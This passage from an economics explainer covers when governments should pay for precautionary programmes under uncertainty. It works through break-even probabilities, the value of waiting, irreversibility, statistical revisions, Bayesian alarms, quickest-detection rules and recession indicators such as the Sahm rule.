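| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 1 or less | 3 or more | 0.25 |

Ministers who want certainty before they act are right only in the top row, where delay costs nothing.

The calculation so far assumes that the programme costs the same whether it starts early or late. A late programme may cost more, because a breach can cut tax revenue and alarm lenders just when the government needs to borrow. Suppose that borrowing after a breach doubles the programme's cost to society, from 1 to 2. Waiting then yields only 0.5 in a breach, or 0.5p on average, and spending now is better when p is greater than 1 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.29. At a probability of 0.30, the right decision changes from waiting to spending, but only narrowly, with spending now worth 0.20 and waiting worth 0.15. High public debt therefore makes spending today more expensive,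 which is a reason to wait, but it can raise the cost of spending after a breach even more, which is a reason to act early.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the government learns something. Suppose the probability is 0.30 and a year passes with no new evidence. The late programme would avoid an expected loss of 0.75 at a cost of 1, so the government would not buy it, and it would have lost the 0.20 that early spending was worth. Bernanke makes the same point about firms, arguing that uncertainty unlikely to shrink soon should not affect the decision. Anyone who proposes a delay should be able to say what evidence will arrive and when.

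Valuable information is still not a sufficient reason to wait. Fisher argues that quasi-option value is formally the same as the option to postpone in the theory of business investment, but the two differ in the worked example. At a breach probability of 0.60, a government that had already decided to wait would gain an expected 0.4 percent of GDP from learning the truth, because it would otherwise buy the late programme without knowing whether it was needed, with a 40 percent chance of wasting 1 percent of GDP. The option to postpone is worth nothing at that probability, because the government should spend now.

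### Why the size of the disaster drops out

The 4 that early spending avoids does not appear in C ÷ (C + D). Bernanke's 1983 article named this feature of investment decisions the "bad news principle". Maoz (2004) explains in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* that a firm's willingness to invest today depends on how bad the bad news might be, not on the size of the possible good news. The firm will collect the profits that follow good news whether it invests now or waits, so those profits cancel out of the comparison.

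For a precautionary programme, the bad news is that there was no breach, because the money has then bought nothing. If there was a breach, the programme is worthwhile, and the government ends up running it whether it acts now or waits a year. In that case, the two plans differ only in the loss that the year's delay adds.

If the breach were far worse, buying the programme now could avoid a loss of 40 percent of GDP, and buying it later could avoid 38.5 percent. The simple test would justify spending at any probability above 0.025. But the cost of delay is still 1.5 percent, so the government should wait unless the probability exceeds 0.40. At a probability of 0.10, spending now is worth 3 percent of GDP and waiting is worth 3.75 percent.

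In practice, a worse disaster usually makes delay more expensive too. If the programme in the example avoided 8 now and 5 later, the cost of delay would be 3 and the break-even probability 0.25. The larger loss justifies earlier action here because it raises the cost of delay. A minister who argues for urgency from the scale of a disaster therefore needs to show how much worse the outcome would be if the government started next year.

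Waiting can be right even when every available investment is profitable. Bernanke imagines an economy that imports energy and whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Firms can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay well if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which pay moderately either way. Both kinds are certain to earn something, and idle resources earn nothing. Yet firms may build neither for a time, because they learn more about which machine they will want with each month that the cartel survives. Once they are confident that it will last, they invest everything they have saved up.

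### How far benefits must exceed costs

A government often learns about a programme's benefits gradually rather than on a single date. Its estimate rises and falls as evidence comes in, and it can commit at any time. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when to stop waiting under these conditions. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park, which would permanently ruin the park.

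Let V be the present value of the project's benefits if the investor builds it today, and F its fixed cost. V changes at random, with a yearly volatility (standard deviation) of σ. The interest rate is r. The payout rate δ is the yearly benefit that the investor forgoes by not having built, as a share of V, so V grows on average at r − δ. The best plan is to build as soon as V reaches some level V*, and the value of this plan today is

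(V* − F) × (V ÷ V*)^ε

The first part is the net gain on the day of building. The second part discounts it, allowing for the fact that V may take a long time to reach V* and may never do so. The exponent ε is the positive solution of

½σ²ε(ε − 1) + (r − δ)ε = r

Aiming 1 percent higher adds 1 percent of V* to the eventual gain, but it also lowers the discount factor by about ε percent. The best target is the level at which these two effects cancel, where V* = ε(V* − F). Rearranged, this gives the rule:

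V* ÷ F = ε ÷ (ε − 1)

With interest and payout rates of 4 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, V has no average growth and σ² is 0.04. McDonald and Siegel note that 20 percent is about the yearly volatility of the stock market. The equation for ε becomes 0.02ε(ε − 1) = 0.04, so ε is 2 and the multiple is also 2, which means the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. If the benefits are 1.5 times the cost, building at once yields a net gain of 0.50 per unit of cost, but the right to build later is worth 0.56. If the benefits only equal the cost today, that right is still worth 0.25 per unit of cost.

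The multiple falls quickly as the expected loss from delay grows. With an interest rate of 2 percent and a volatility of about 14 percent, McDonald and Siegel again find a multiple of 2 if V has no trend. The multiple is about 1.2 if V is expected to shrink by 5 percent a year, and 1.04 if it is expected to shrink by 25 percent. The multiple also falls if the project might suddenly become worthless, as prevention would after a breach, because that chance acts like an addition to the interest rate. In the 4 percent case, a 10 percent yearly chance lowers the multiple from 2 to about 1.5.

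At the worked example's break-even probability of 0.40, the programme avoids an expected loss of 1.6 for a cost of 1, so expected benefits must be 1.6 times the cost to justify acting now. A year's delay loses over a third of the programme's benefit, compared with 4 percent a year for McDonald and Siegel's investor. The multiple is still as high as 1.6 only because a single year settles the question. If late borrowing doubles the later cost, the multiple falls to about 1.14. A finance ministry that always required benefits of twice the cost would not spend in the example until the probability reached 0.50, so it would wrongly wait at probabilities between 0.40 and 0.50.

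### Sunk spending against lasting damage

A government has reason to delay spending that it cannot reverse, but waiting may let irreversible damage accumulate. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, weighs these two kinds of irreversibility in a model of pollution policy.

A government can pay $2 billion, none of it recoverable, to end emissions of 300,000 tons a year. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the stock disappears naturally each year. In ten years, the government will learn whether the annual damage per ton has risen to $30 or fallen to $10, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The interest rate is 4 percent. Ending emissions today would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, so the policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million.

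Waiting is slightly better. Postponing the $2 billion, with an even chance of never paying it, is worth $1.330 billion to the government. But waiting also allows ten more years of emissions, and if the damage per ton falls to $10, emissions continue for good because the policy is no longer worth adopting. These added emissions cost $1.243 billion. Pindyck changes one assumption at a time to see what determines whether waiting is better.

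| Case | Saving from waiting ($ billion) | Damage from waiting ($ billion) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 1.330 | 1.243 | Wait |
| Pollution disappears half as fast | 1.330 | 1.492 | Act now |
| Future damage per ton is $0 or $40 | 1.330 | 0.824 | Wait |
| The government can recover 90 percent of the cost | 0.726 | 0.824 | Act now |

Longer-lasting damage favours action, as expected. More surprisingly, a wider range of future damage makes the argument for waiting much stronger, even though the worst outcome is worse. If damage rises to $40 a ton, the government adopts the policy whether it acts now or waits, but if damage falls to zero, early adoption will have been a pure waste. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle" because the outcome that matters is the one that is good for society and bad for the investment.

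Recoverable spending strengthens the case for acting early because a false alarm wastes less money. In Pindyck's model, the government has to recover about three quarters of the cost before acting now becomes the better choice. In the worked example, a smaller share can be enough. Suppose half the programme's cost is recoverable if there is no breach, perhaps because hospitals can use the emergency stock for other patients. A false alarm then wastes 0.5, and the break-even probability falls from 0.40 to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1.5), or 0.25. A government that wants to act early should therefore look for programmes whose assets it can reuse or resell.

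Pindyck also solves a version in which the government can act at any time and the pollution never disappears. Even though the pollution is permanent, the benefits had to be more than twice the cost before adoption was worthwhile, under his main assumptions about volatility and at every level of pollution he considered. Most of this margin came from uncertainty about how much harm each unit of pollution does. Uncertainty about the amount of pollution added little once the stock was large. Sunk costs dominate in this model, but it has no threshold. Damage rises smoothly with the stock of pollution, so waiting causes some extra harm but never removes the chance to avert a collapse.

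In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims and Finnoff (2016) re-examine the earlier finding that the effect of sunk costs is often larger than the effect of irreversible damage. They consider the case where a tipping point triggers the damage and nobody knows when it will be crossed. Using a biological invasion as their example, they find that the result depends on how one defines precaution and how irreversible one believes the damage is. They suggest that this may be why disputes over environmental policy last so long. Two experts can agree about the costs and the probabilities and still disagree about timing if only one of them thinks a later government could repair the damage.

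An earlier presentation of the problem, *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy* (Sims and Finnoff, 2014), compares two thresholds. At the economic threshold, the problem is serious enough to justify the sunk cost of a response. At the environmental threshold, the damage becomes irreversible. The example is the Asian carp, which has spread north through the Mississippi River and could enter the Great Lakes by the Illinois waterway. Most experts expect eradication to be impossible once the fish is established there. A government that waits for a sound economic case acts in time if the economic threshold comes first, but too late if the environmental threshold does, even though it has followed its rule correctly.

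A high multiple, such as a rule that benefits must be twice the cost, delays the response and makes it more likely that the point of no return arrives first. In the worked example, if that point came within the coming year, a late programme would avoid little or no damage. This case is the bottom row of the earlier table, where the option to wait has no value and the break-even probability is 0.25. Whether sunk costs or lasting damage should carry more weight therefore depends on how much of the benefit remains after a delay, which a government has to estimate for each programme.

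### Noisy damage and unknown trends

In *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption*, Basei, Ferrari and Rodosthenous (2023) show that whether great uncertainty is a reason to wait or to act depends on what is uncertain. In their model, the social cost of each unit of pollution fluctuates at random around a trend. The trend is either upward or downward, at the same rate in both cases, and the government cannot observe which. It revises its probability that the trend is upward as it observes the costs, and pays a sunk cost to end emissions once that probability passes a critical level.

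In the numerical results, greater volatility delays action on average, as in McDonald and Siegel. A larger unknown trend brings action forward, even though it also makes the future more uncertain. The explanation is that the government's beliefs move at a speed proportional to the size of the trend divided by the volatility. The government therefore detects a strong trend soon, but it can take years to detect a weak one.

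These averages cover only the cases where the government eventually adopts the policy. When the possible trends are far apart, the government spends less time watching and learning, and is more likely either to act at once or never to act. The critical probability rises over time, so a government that has watched for years without acting should require stronger evidence than it did at the start. The government acts earlier on pollutants that disappear slowly.

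The volatility in this model is real movement in the damage, which may fall and make the policy unnecessary. Errors in measuring the damage also slow learning, but they create no chance that the damage itself will fall. A government should therefore be careful about citing unreliable statistics as a reason for delay. If the evidence will take three years to become clear instead of one, the cost of delay is usually larger, so the break-even probability, C ÷ (C + D), is lower.

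### Whether the prospect of learning calls for more precaution

In the worked example, the prospect of learning raises the break-even probability from 0.25 to 0.40, so it is a reason for less precaution now. Supporters of the precautionary principle sometimes conclude the opposite, that a society which expects science to improve should take more precaution today than one which expects to learn nothing. This claim goes further than the version of the principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The Rio version is compatible with the rule C ÷ (C + D), under which certainty is necessary only if delay costs nothing.

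Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) test this claim in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*. In their model, people consume a good in two periods and may later find that it is toxic. The damage occurs in the second period and is proportional to everything consumed so far, less whatever has decayed. Before choosing their second-period consumption, people receive scientific news about how toxic the good is. Gollier and colleagues compare two societies that face the same risk and begin with the same beliefs, but one expects more informative news. Precaution means consuming less in the first period.

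They build on a theorem that Epstein published in 1980. Better information spreads out the beliefs that people may hold later, because informative news can move them a long way in either direction, but it leaves the average of those beliefs unchanged. The effect of one more unit of consumption today on future welfare depends on those later beliefs. If this effect is a concave function of beliefs (curving downwards, like an arch), spreading the beliefs out lowers its average, so a society that expects better information should consume less today. If the function is convex (curving upwards, like a bowl), that society should consume more. Epstein's condition is exact, but it does not by itself determine which way the function curves in a given problem.

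Gollier and colleagues trace the answer to two features of people's preferences. Let v be the utility, or welfare, a person gets from a given amount of consumption, and let v′, v″ and v‴ be its first three derivatives.

absolute risk aversion A = −v″ ÷ v′

absolute prudence P = −v‴ ÷ v″

Risk aversion (A) measures how much a person dislikes a gamble, and prudence (P) measures how strongly they prepare for one by saving more when future income becomes riskier. Better information leads to more precaution only if prudence is more than twice risk aversion (P > 2A).

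The condition reflects two opposing effects. Better information lets people adjust their later consumption to the facts, so they expect to be better off and have less reason to limit consumption today. The strength of this effect depends on risk aversion. But adjusting to news also makes their later exposure to the risk more variable, and prudent people prepare for that by consuming less now.

The condition P > 2A is easy to check for constant relative risk aversion, a widely used form of utility. A person with these preferences would pay the same share of their wealth to avoid a gamble over a given percentage of it, however rich they were. If x is consumption and γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion, marginal utility is v′ = x^(−γ). Differentiating gives absolute risk aversion, A = γ ÷ x, and absolute prudence, P = (γ + 1) ÷ x. The condition then becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, which is true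 only if γ is less than 1.

| Relative risk aversion γ | Prudence P | Twice risk aversion, 2A | Effect of better information on precaution now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 ÷ x | 1 ÷ x | More |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 2 ÷ x | 2 ÷ x | None |
| 2 | 3 ÷ x | 4 ÷ x | Less |

Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, according to Gollier and colleagues, and explaining the high returns on shares requires a value of about 30. The condition may therefore hold, but it isn't safe to assume so. Several well-known climate models assumed logarithmic utility, which may help explain why learning hardly affected the best policy in those models.

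The effect can be large where it exists. In a numerical example by Gollier and colleagues with γ at 0.5, first-period consumption falls from 10 to 4 when the news improves from worthless to good enough to shift even odds to 70–30. Consumption falls below 2 if people also cannot remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. This further drop is Arrow and Fisher's irreversibility effect, which here reinforces the effect of prudence. With γ at 2, the two effects work in opposite directions, and better information can raise or lower consumption depending on how good it already is.

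Even P > 2A does not guarantee that better information calls for more precaution for every risk. It is sufficient if the risk is small or has only two possible outcomes, or if the utility function belongs to the family in which risk tolerance, 1 ÷ A, is linear in consumption. Gollier and colleagues prove that for any utility function outside that family, one can construct a case in which better information calls for more precaution and another in which it calls for less. Attitudes to risk alone therefore cannot justify the general claim, because the effect also depends on the shape of the risk.

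The result also depends on which decisions are hard to reverse. Gollier and colleagues assume that polluters cannot take back what they have emitted. They cite Kolstad, who assumed that a society cannot quickly undo its investment in pollution control and found that precaution was then no longer the best policy. Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Acting in the Darkness*, note that expecting more precise information can raise current emissions. They also question the assumption, common since Arrow and Fisher, that information arrives whatever people do. A government can sometimes learn by acting, for instance by taking a small first step, and the value of what it learns is then a reason to spend.

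Gollier and colleagues' condition does not carry over directly to the worked example, even if the risk has only two outcomes, breach or no breach, and people are prudent enough. In their model, society takes precaution by consuming a little less, which it can do in any amount and without sinking money into a project. The government in the worked example has to buy a whole programme that is worthless if there was no breach. To argue that the prospect of better science is a reason to spend now, the government has to show that waiting would destroy options that spending would preserve, and how large that loss would be. The worked example accounts for this evidence in the cost of delay.

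## Judging from late and revised data whether the threshold has been crossed

The break-even probability of 0.40 is based on the assumption that after waiting a year the government will know for certain whether the threshold has been crossed. In practice it will have only another year of statistics, some of them late, some drawn from samples and some due for revision. Poor statistics make the government's estimate of the probability today less precise, and they also reduce what it can gain by waiting.

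### Why the latest figure can mislead

An exact figure can still be out of date. In May 2026, for example, the official Philippine debt figure was seventeen months old. Suppose a figure this old proved that there had been no breach by its date, and that the chance of a breach is 2 percent in any month. The chance that one has happened since is 1 − 0.98^17, or about 0.29, above the basic break-even probability of 0.25. With a monthly chance of 1 percent, it would be 0.16. Official verdicts can take even longer than official data. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (Sikand and Zhang, 2026) reports that the institute that dates Japan's recessions announces them, on average, 26.5 months after they begin.

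Statistical offices save time by surveying only a sample of people or firms, which introduces sampling error. The monthly American payroll count comes from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026). A larger sample reduces this error but does not help if the firms that reply differ from those that do not. For example, a firm that has just closed may stop replying, so a survey can miss job losses at the start of a downturn. In Britain, so few people were answering the labour force survey by October 2023 that the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates.

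The US Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its payroll survey once a year against the tax reports that nearly all employers must file. Fox Business' *US job growth through March revised lower by 911K* (2025) says this benchmarking reduces the non-response and reporting errors that build up from month to month. The tax reports are more complete than the survey, but the Bureau says they arrive too late to replace it.

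Recent benchmark revisions have varied widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated employment in March 2025 by 911,000 jobs. The final figure was 861,000 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), or 0.5 percent of employment, compared with an average revision of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years. The error had made job growth look about 72,000 a month higher than it was over twelve months. *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* (Sheehan, 2026) notes that the final revision for 2024 was also downward, by 598,000. The preliminary revision for March 2026 is downward by 79,000, with the final figure due in February 2027. If that estimate holds, lowering the 2026 count by the size of the 2025 revision would have made it about 780,000 jobs too low.

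Revised data can also show a downturn that was not clear in the first figures. Michaillat (2026), in *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests*, gives an example from the economist James Hamilton. In January 2002, the published GDP figures gave no clear sign of a US recession. By the end of that year, the revised figures showed output falling in three successive quarters of 2001.

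### Noise and news

When a statistic has a history of large revisions, a government should discount the first figure if those revisions corrected measurement error (noise), but not if they added information that was unavailable at first publication (news).

Noise is accidental error in the first figure, unrelated to the truth. An unusually bad first figure then probably owes part of its badness to error, and later revisions will tend to bring it back towards normal. A government can make that adjustment in advance:

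best estimate = usual value + k × (first figure − usual value)

k = variance of the true value ÷ (variance of the true value + variance of the error)

The noisier the first figure, the smaller k is, and the closer the best estimate lies to the usual value.

News is information that nobody had when the office made its first estimate. If the office used everything it knew, the later revision is as likely to raise the figure as to lower it, whatever the first figure was. In that case, the first figure may still be far from the truth, but it is the best estimate available, and discounting it would make it worse.

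Whether revisions are news or noise can determine whether spending is justified. Suppose that damage rises sharply once output is more than 3 percent below normal, and that the first figure puts it 4 percent below. Revisions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If they are all news, the best estimate stays at 4 percent below normal and the probability of a breach is 0.69. If they are all noise, and the true deviation from normal also has a standard deviation of 2 points, then k is 0.5, the best estimate is 2 percent below normal, and the probability of a breach is 0.24. Spending at once is justified in the first case but not in the second, even though the first figure and the typical size of revisions are the same.

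Past revisions to a statistic can show whether they corrected noise in the first figures or added news, meaning information that was not available when those figures were published. If low first figures have tended to be revised up and high ones down, the first figures contained noise. If the revisions are unrelated to the first figures, they were news.

### Quantities that nobody observes

Some thresholds depend on a quantity that statistical offices can never measure directly. One such quantity is the output gap, the difference between actual output and what the economy can sustain, which governments use to judge how much support a weak economy needs. Analysts estimate sustainable output by drawing a trend through the data. When output drops by 3 percent, they need growth data from later years to tell whether output has fallen below an unchanged trend or the trend itself has fallen.

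*The Unreliability of Output-Gap Estimates in Real Time* (Orphanides and van Norden, 2002), the classic study of this problem, compared estimates of the output gap made with the data available at the time against later estimates for the same dates. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself, and errors tended to carry over from one period to the next. Most of the revisions came from the difficulty of estimating a trend at the end of a series, where there are no later observations, rather than from corrections to the published data. Better surveys would therefore have removed only a minor part of the error.

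Revisions to the Federal Reserve's more recent estimates of the output gap are still as large as the gap itself. An earlier study found that the estimates became more reliable after the mid-1990s. *The Federal Reserve's output gap* repeats the test with final figures that include the revisions made after the global financial crisis, and finds a much smaller improvement.

Cattelan and Nandwa (2026), in *Output Gap Uncertainty and Fiscal Policy Adjustment in Real-Time in Emerging Economies*, studied 112 countries from 1998 to 2022. For each year, they compared the IMF's spring estimate of that year's output gap, which a government could have used at the time, with the IMF's autumn 2022 estimate for the same year. The standard deviation of the error was 2.4 percentage points in advanced economies and 3.7 in emerging ones. The later estimates were higher on average, by 0.8 and 1.2 points respectively,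 so economies were usually stronger than first estimated.

These revisions reflected errors in the first estimates as well as new information. For each point by which the first estimate was lower, the eventual revision was about 0.4 points higher in advanced economies and 0.2 points higher in emerging ones. A government that saw a first estimate of a deep slump should therefore have expected the slump to be somewhat milder. In emerging economies, the revisions between spring and autumn of the same year did not follow this pattern. Cattelan and Nandwa do not take this as a sign of accuracy, because the larger corrections there came later.

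Governments responded less to the estimated gap when the errors were larger. With no error, they loosened their budgets by 0.68 percent of GDP in response to a one-point fall in the estimated gap, excluding interest and the automatic effects of the slump. With an error of one standard deviation, they loosened by 0.55 percent, about a fifth less.

This result is less firm than the evidence on the size of the errors. It comes from 423 observations, and the effect of error is no longer statistically significant in an alternative version of the analysis, although a standard test favours the version that finds an effect. The analysis also measures error by the revision made between spring and autumn, which no government could have seen in spring. A finance ministry with better information than the IMF would appear to respond weakly to the IMF's estimate whenever that estimate was badly wrong,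 even if the ministry was not being cautious.

Cattelan and Nandwa also model a government that wants to close the output gap and limit its debt but distrusts its figures, so it plans for the worst case consistent with them. After a fall in output, this government raises spending by slightly less than one that trusts its figures. Output falls further at first and then recovers faster, and debt stays lower. The government holds back because, with the values chosen for the model, it fears excessive debt more than a deeper slump. If it cares less about debt, it responds as strongly as a government without doubts. The model explains how distrust could weaken the response, but it is not separate evidence that distrust does so, since Cattelan and Nandwa set the degree of distrust to reproduce the weaker response in their data.

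### Alarms and reassurances

Bayes' rule shows how far an unreliable signal should change a probability. Suppose the government starts with a breach probability of 0.20 and consults an indicator with a hit rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. It raises an alarm in 80 percent of cases where there has been a breach and in 20 percent of cases where there has not. In 1,000 such situations there would be 200 breaches, of which 160 would set off the alarm. Among the 800 situations without a breach, 160 would also set it off. Half of all alarms would therefore be right, so an alarm raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.50. If there is no alarm, 40 breaches remain among 680 situations, and the probability falls to about 0.06. In general, with p as the starting probability:

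probability after an alarm = hit rate × p ÷ (hit rate × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The next table keeps the starting probability at 0.20 and changes the quality of the indicator.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Probability after an alarm | Probability after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 0.83 | 0.01 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

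The less reliable the data, the less a government can infer from either an alarm or the absence of one. A minister who dismisses a bad figure because the statistics are unreliable cannot then take comfort from a good figure in the same series. A reassuring figure may also be too weak as evidence to change the decision. If the government starts with a probability of 0.60 and the 80 percent indicator raises no alarm, the probability falls only to 0.27, still above the basic break-even probability of 0.25.

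Several alarms are much stronger evidence than one only if their errors are independent. A second alarm from an independent indicator of the same quality would raise the probability of a crossing from 0.50 to 0.80. Two reports that draw on the same survey share its errors, so the second adds little, even if newspapers treat it as confirmation.

### Waiting for an imperfect signal

Poor data also make waiting less attractive. Suppose that, in the worked example, the only new evidence in a year's time will be the 80 percent indicator, and that the government will then spend if it raises an alarm. If there has been a breach, the alarm comes with probability 0.8 and the late programme brings a net benefit of 1.5. If there has not, a false alarm comes with probability 0.2 and wastes 1. The expected net benefit of waiting is

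0.8 × 1.5 × p − 0.2 × 1 × (1 − p) = 1.4p − 0.2

Spending now is worth 4p − 1, as before. The two options are worth the same when 2.6p = 0.8, so the break-even probability is about 0.31 instead of 0.40.

| Next year's signal | Expected net benefit of waiting | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.5p | 0.40 |
| 90% hits, 10% false alarms | 1.45p − 0.1 | 0.35 |
| 80% hits, 20% false alarms | 1.4p − 0.2 | 0.31 |
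| 70% hits, 30% false alarms | 1.35p − 0.3 | 0.26 |
| No new information | 0 at the break-even point | 0.25 |

When data are poor, an alarm today raises the probability of a crossing by less, but a lower probability can be enough to justify spending. For example, if a government starts at a probability of 0.12, an alarm from the 80 percent indicator raises it to 0.35. The government should then wait if it expects certainty next year, but spend now if it expects only another reading of the same quality.

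### What better statistics are worth

The same example shows how much better data is worth. At a probability of 0.35, spending now is worth 0.40 percent of GDP and waiting for the noisy signal is worth 0.29, so the government does better to spend now. If it could count on a perfect signal next year, waiting would be worth 0.525. Replacing the noisy signal with a perfect one is therefore worth 0.125 percent of GDP, an eighth of the programme's cost. This gain is measured from 0.40 rather than 0.29 because a government with only the noisy signal would not wait.

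| Probability of a breach | Best plan with the noisy signal | Best plan with a perfect signal | Value of the improvement (percent of GDP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Never spend: 0 | Wait: 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.20 | Wait: 0.08 | Wait: 0.30 | 0.22 |
| 0.30 | Wait: 0.22 | Wait: 0.45 | 0.23 |
| 0.35 | Spend now: 0.40 | Wait: 0.525 | 0.125 |
| 0.60 | Spend now: 1.40 | Spend now: 1.40 | 0 |

Better statistics are worth most when the decision is close. At 0.60 they are worth nothing for this purpose, because the government should spend before they arrive. (They may still help with other decisions, which is one reason a single programme rarely has to pay for a whole survey.)

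An early, noisy reading can be worth more than a late, accurate one. Suppose the government still puts the probability of a crossing at 0.35, but could get a reading from the 80 percent indicator today and spend at once only if it raised an alarm. That plan is worth 0.8 × 3 × 0.35 − 0.2 × 1 × 0.65, or 0.71 percent of GDP, even if nothing more became known later. This is 0.31 more than spending today without the reading, while a perfect reading in a year adds 0.125. A statistical office that delays publication to remove the last errors may therefore make its figures less useful to anyone who has to act on them.

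### Deciding as the evidence comes in

Many indicators come out every month, so the government faces the same decision repeatedly. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) traces its theory to factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s, when inspectors wanted to notice a faulty machine early without stopping the line for every odd measurement. In the 1960s, the mathematician Albert Shiryaev found the best rule for someone who can assign probabilities to when the change will happen.

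Shiryaev's watcher updates the probability p of a breach in two steps each period. The first allows for the chance ρ that a breach has happened since the last figure, and the second applies Bayes' rule to the new figure:

q = p + (1 − p) × ρ

new p = q × L ÷ (q × L + 1 − q)

The likelihood ratio L is the probability of the new figure after a breach divided by its probability before one. For the 80 percent indicator, L is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4, when there is an alarm, and 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25, when there is none. Suppose that p, the probability that a breach has occurred, starts at zero and that ρ, the chance of a breach between readings, is 0.05. Then p is 0.17 after one alarm, 0.52 after two and 0.83 after three. If the third reading gives no alarm, p falls to 0.23.

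The best rule is to act as soon as this probability, p, reaches a fixed level. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, explain why a single level is enough. The probability summarises all the information about the breach in past figures, so the watcher can ignore how p reached its current value. The expected cost of acting now is the cost of a false alarm multiplied by 1 − p, which is a straight line that falls to zero as p rises to 1. The expected cost of watching for another period is a curve that bends downwards like an arch. This curve lies below the line when a breach is unlikely and above it when a breach is nearly certain, so the two cross only once, at the level of p where the watcher should act.

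The level at which to act depends on the cost of delay relative to that of a false alarm. In *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models*, Liang (2026) calculates this level for a breach that arrives at a rate of 0.05 per period. The right-hand column adds the level at which someone with no incoming data should act, which is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + cost of delay).

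| Cost of one period's delay (false alarm = 1) | Level at which to act | Level with no incoming data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The prospect of more data raises the level, as it did in the worked example, but hardly at all when delay is very expensive. These levels are far below 0.40 partly because delay costs more here and partly because a breach is bound to happen eventually in this model. An early alarm is therefore only premature, whereas in the worked example there may never be a breach. Liang also proves that the level falls as delay becomes more expensive under much more general conditions, including cases where the damage from delay accelerates.

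Reducing the risk of a false alarm means detecting a real change later. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a change that shifts the average reading by one standard deviation. When they accepted a 12 percent chance of a false alarm, detection took about 7 observations on average. Cutting that chance to 0.6 percent doubled the delay to 14, and cutting it to 0.06 percent raised it to 19. Smaller changes take far longer to detect. In another of their examples, the average shifts by only a tenth of a standard deviation, and the alarm comes about 500 observations after the change, which would be more than 40 years with monthly statistics.

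Shiryaev's result requires the watcher to know how the figures behave before and after a breach, and how likely a breach is in each period. Governments seldom know either with much confidence. The rule also treats each figure as final, so for statistics that are later revised, L should reflect how first releases behaved around past breaches. A government that estimates L from the revised series will put too much trust in new figures.

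### Recession detection as a test

Recessions are a good test of these methods because they recur and committees of economists later date them. The US committee, at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), announces recessions 6.3 months after they begin, on average. It waits to avoid major revisions to its dates.

The best-known faster method is the Sahm rule, which signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level of the previous twelve months. Because the rule is simple, it is easy to write into law as a trigger for spending. In 2024 it signalled an American recession that did not occur. Sikand and Zhang list earlier false alarms in 1934, 1947 and 1959, and more careful tuning would not have prevented them all. Michaillat built 4,356 indicators from the unemployment rate alone, and none identified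 all 15 recessions since 1929 without an error.

He obtained better results by adding job vacancies, which usually fall as unemployment rises. The two series come from separate surveys, so their errors are largely independent, and both undergo only small revisions. From 95,832 ways of smoothing and combining them, he kept the 1,028 that would have made no mistakes between 1929 and 2025. Each has a lower threshold, the highest level the indicator has reached without a recession, and an upper threshold, the lowest peak it has reached during one. The estimated probability of a recession rises from 0 to 1 between them.

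A rule that fits the past perfectly may still fail in future, especially one chosen from so many candidates. Michaillat therefore simulated choosing a classifier at several dates since 1978, using only earlier data, and applying it to the next recession. The table shows the number of months from the start of each recession.

| Start of recession | Probability rises above 0 | Probability reaches 1 | NBER announcement |
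|---|---|---|---|
| February 1980 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| August 1981 | 3 | 10 | 5 |
| August 1990 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| April 2001 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| January 2008 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| March 2020 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Average | 1.2 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

A government that insisted on certainty would have acted, on average, only a month and a half before the committee's announcement, and in 1982 it would have acted five months after it. A government with a break-even probability of 0.40 could have acted earlier. The estimated probability was 0.46 in April 2001, the month the 2001 recession began, and it reached 0.57 in September 1990, seven months before the committee's announcement. These estimates describe uncertainty about where the true threshold lies and do not account for how often recessions happen, so they are not quite the probabilities that Shiryaev's rule requires.

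The simulated watcher missed no recessions but raised one false alarm. It put the probability of a recession above zero in October 2023 and at 1 in July 2024, during the same slowdown in which the Sahm rule gave a false signal. Six of its seven alarms were correct, which is a good record for a precaution with a break-even probability of 0.40, though seven cases are too few to establish a reliable rate. The test also slightly favors the watcher because it uses the current version of the data rather than the figures first published.

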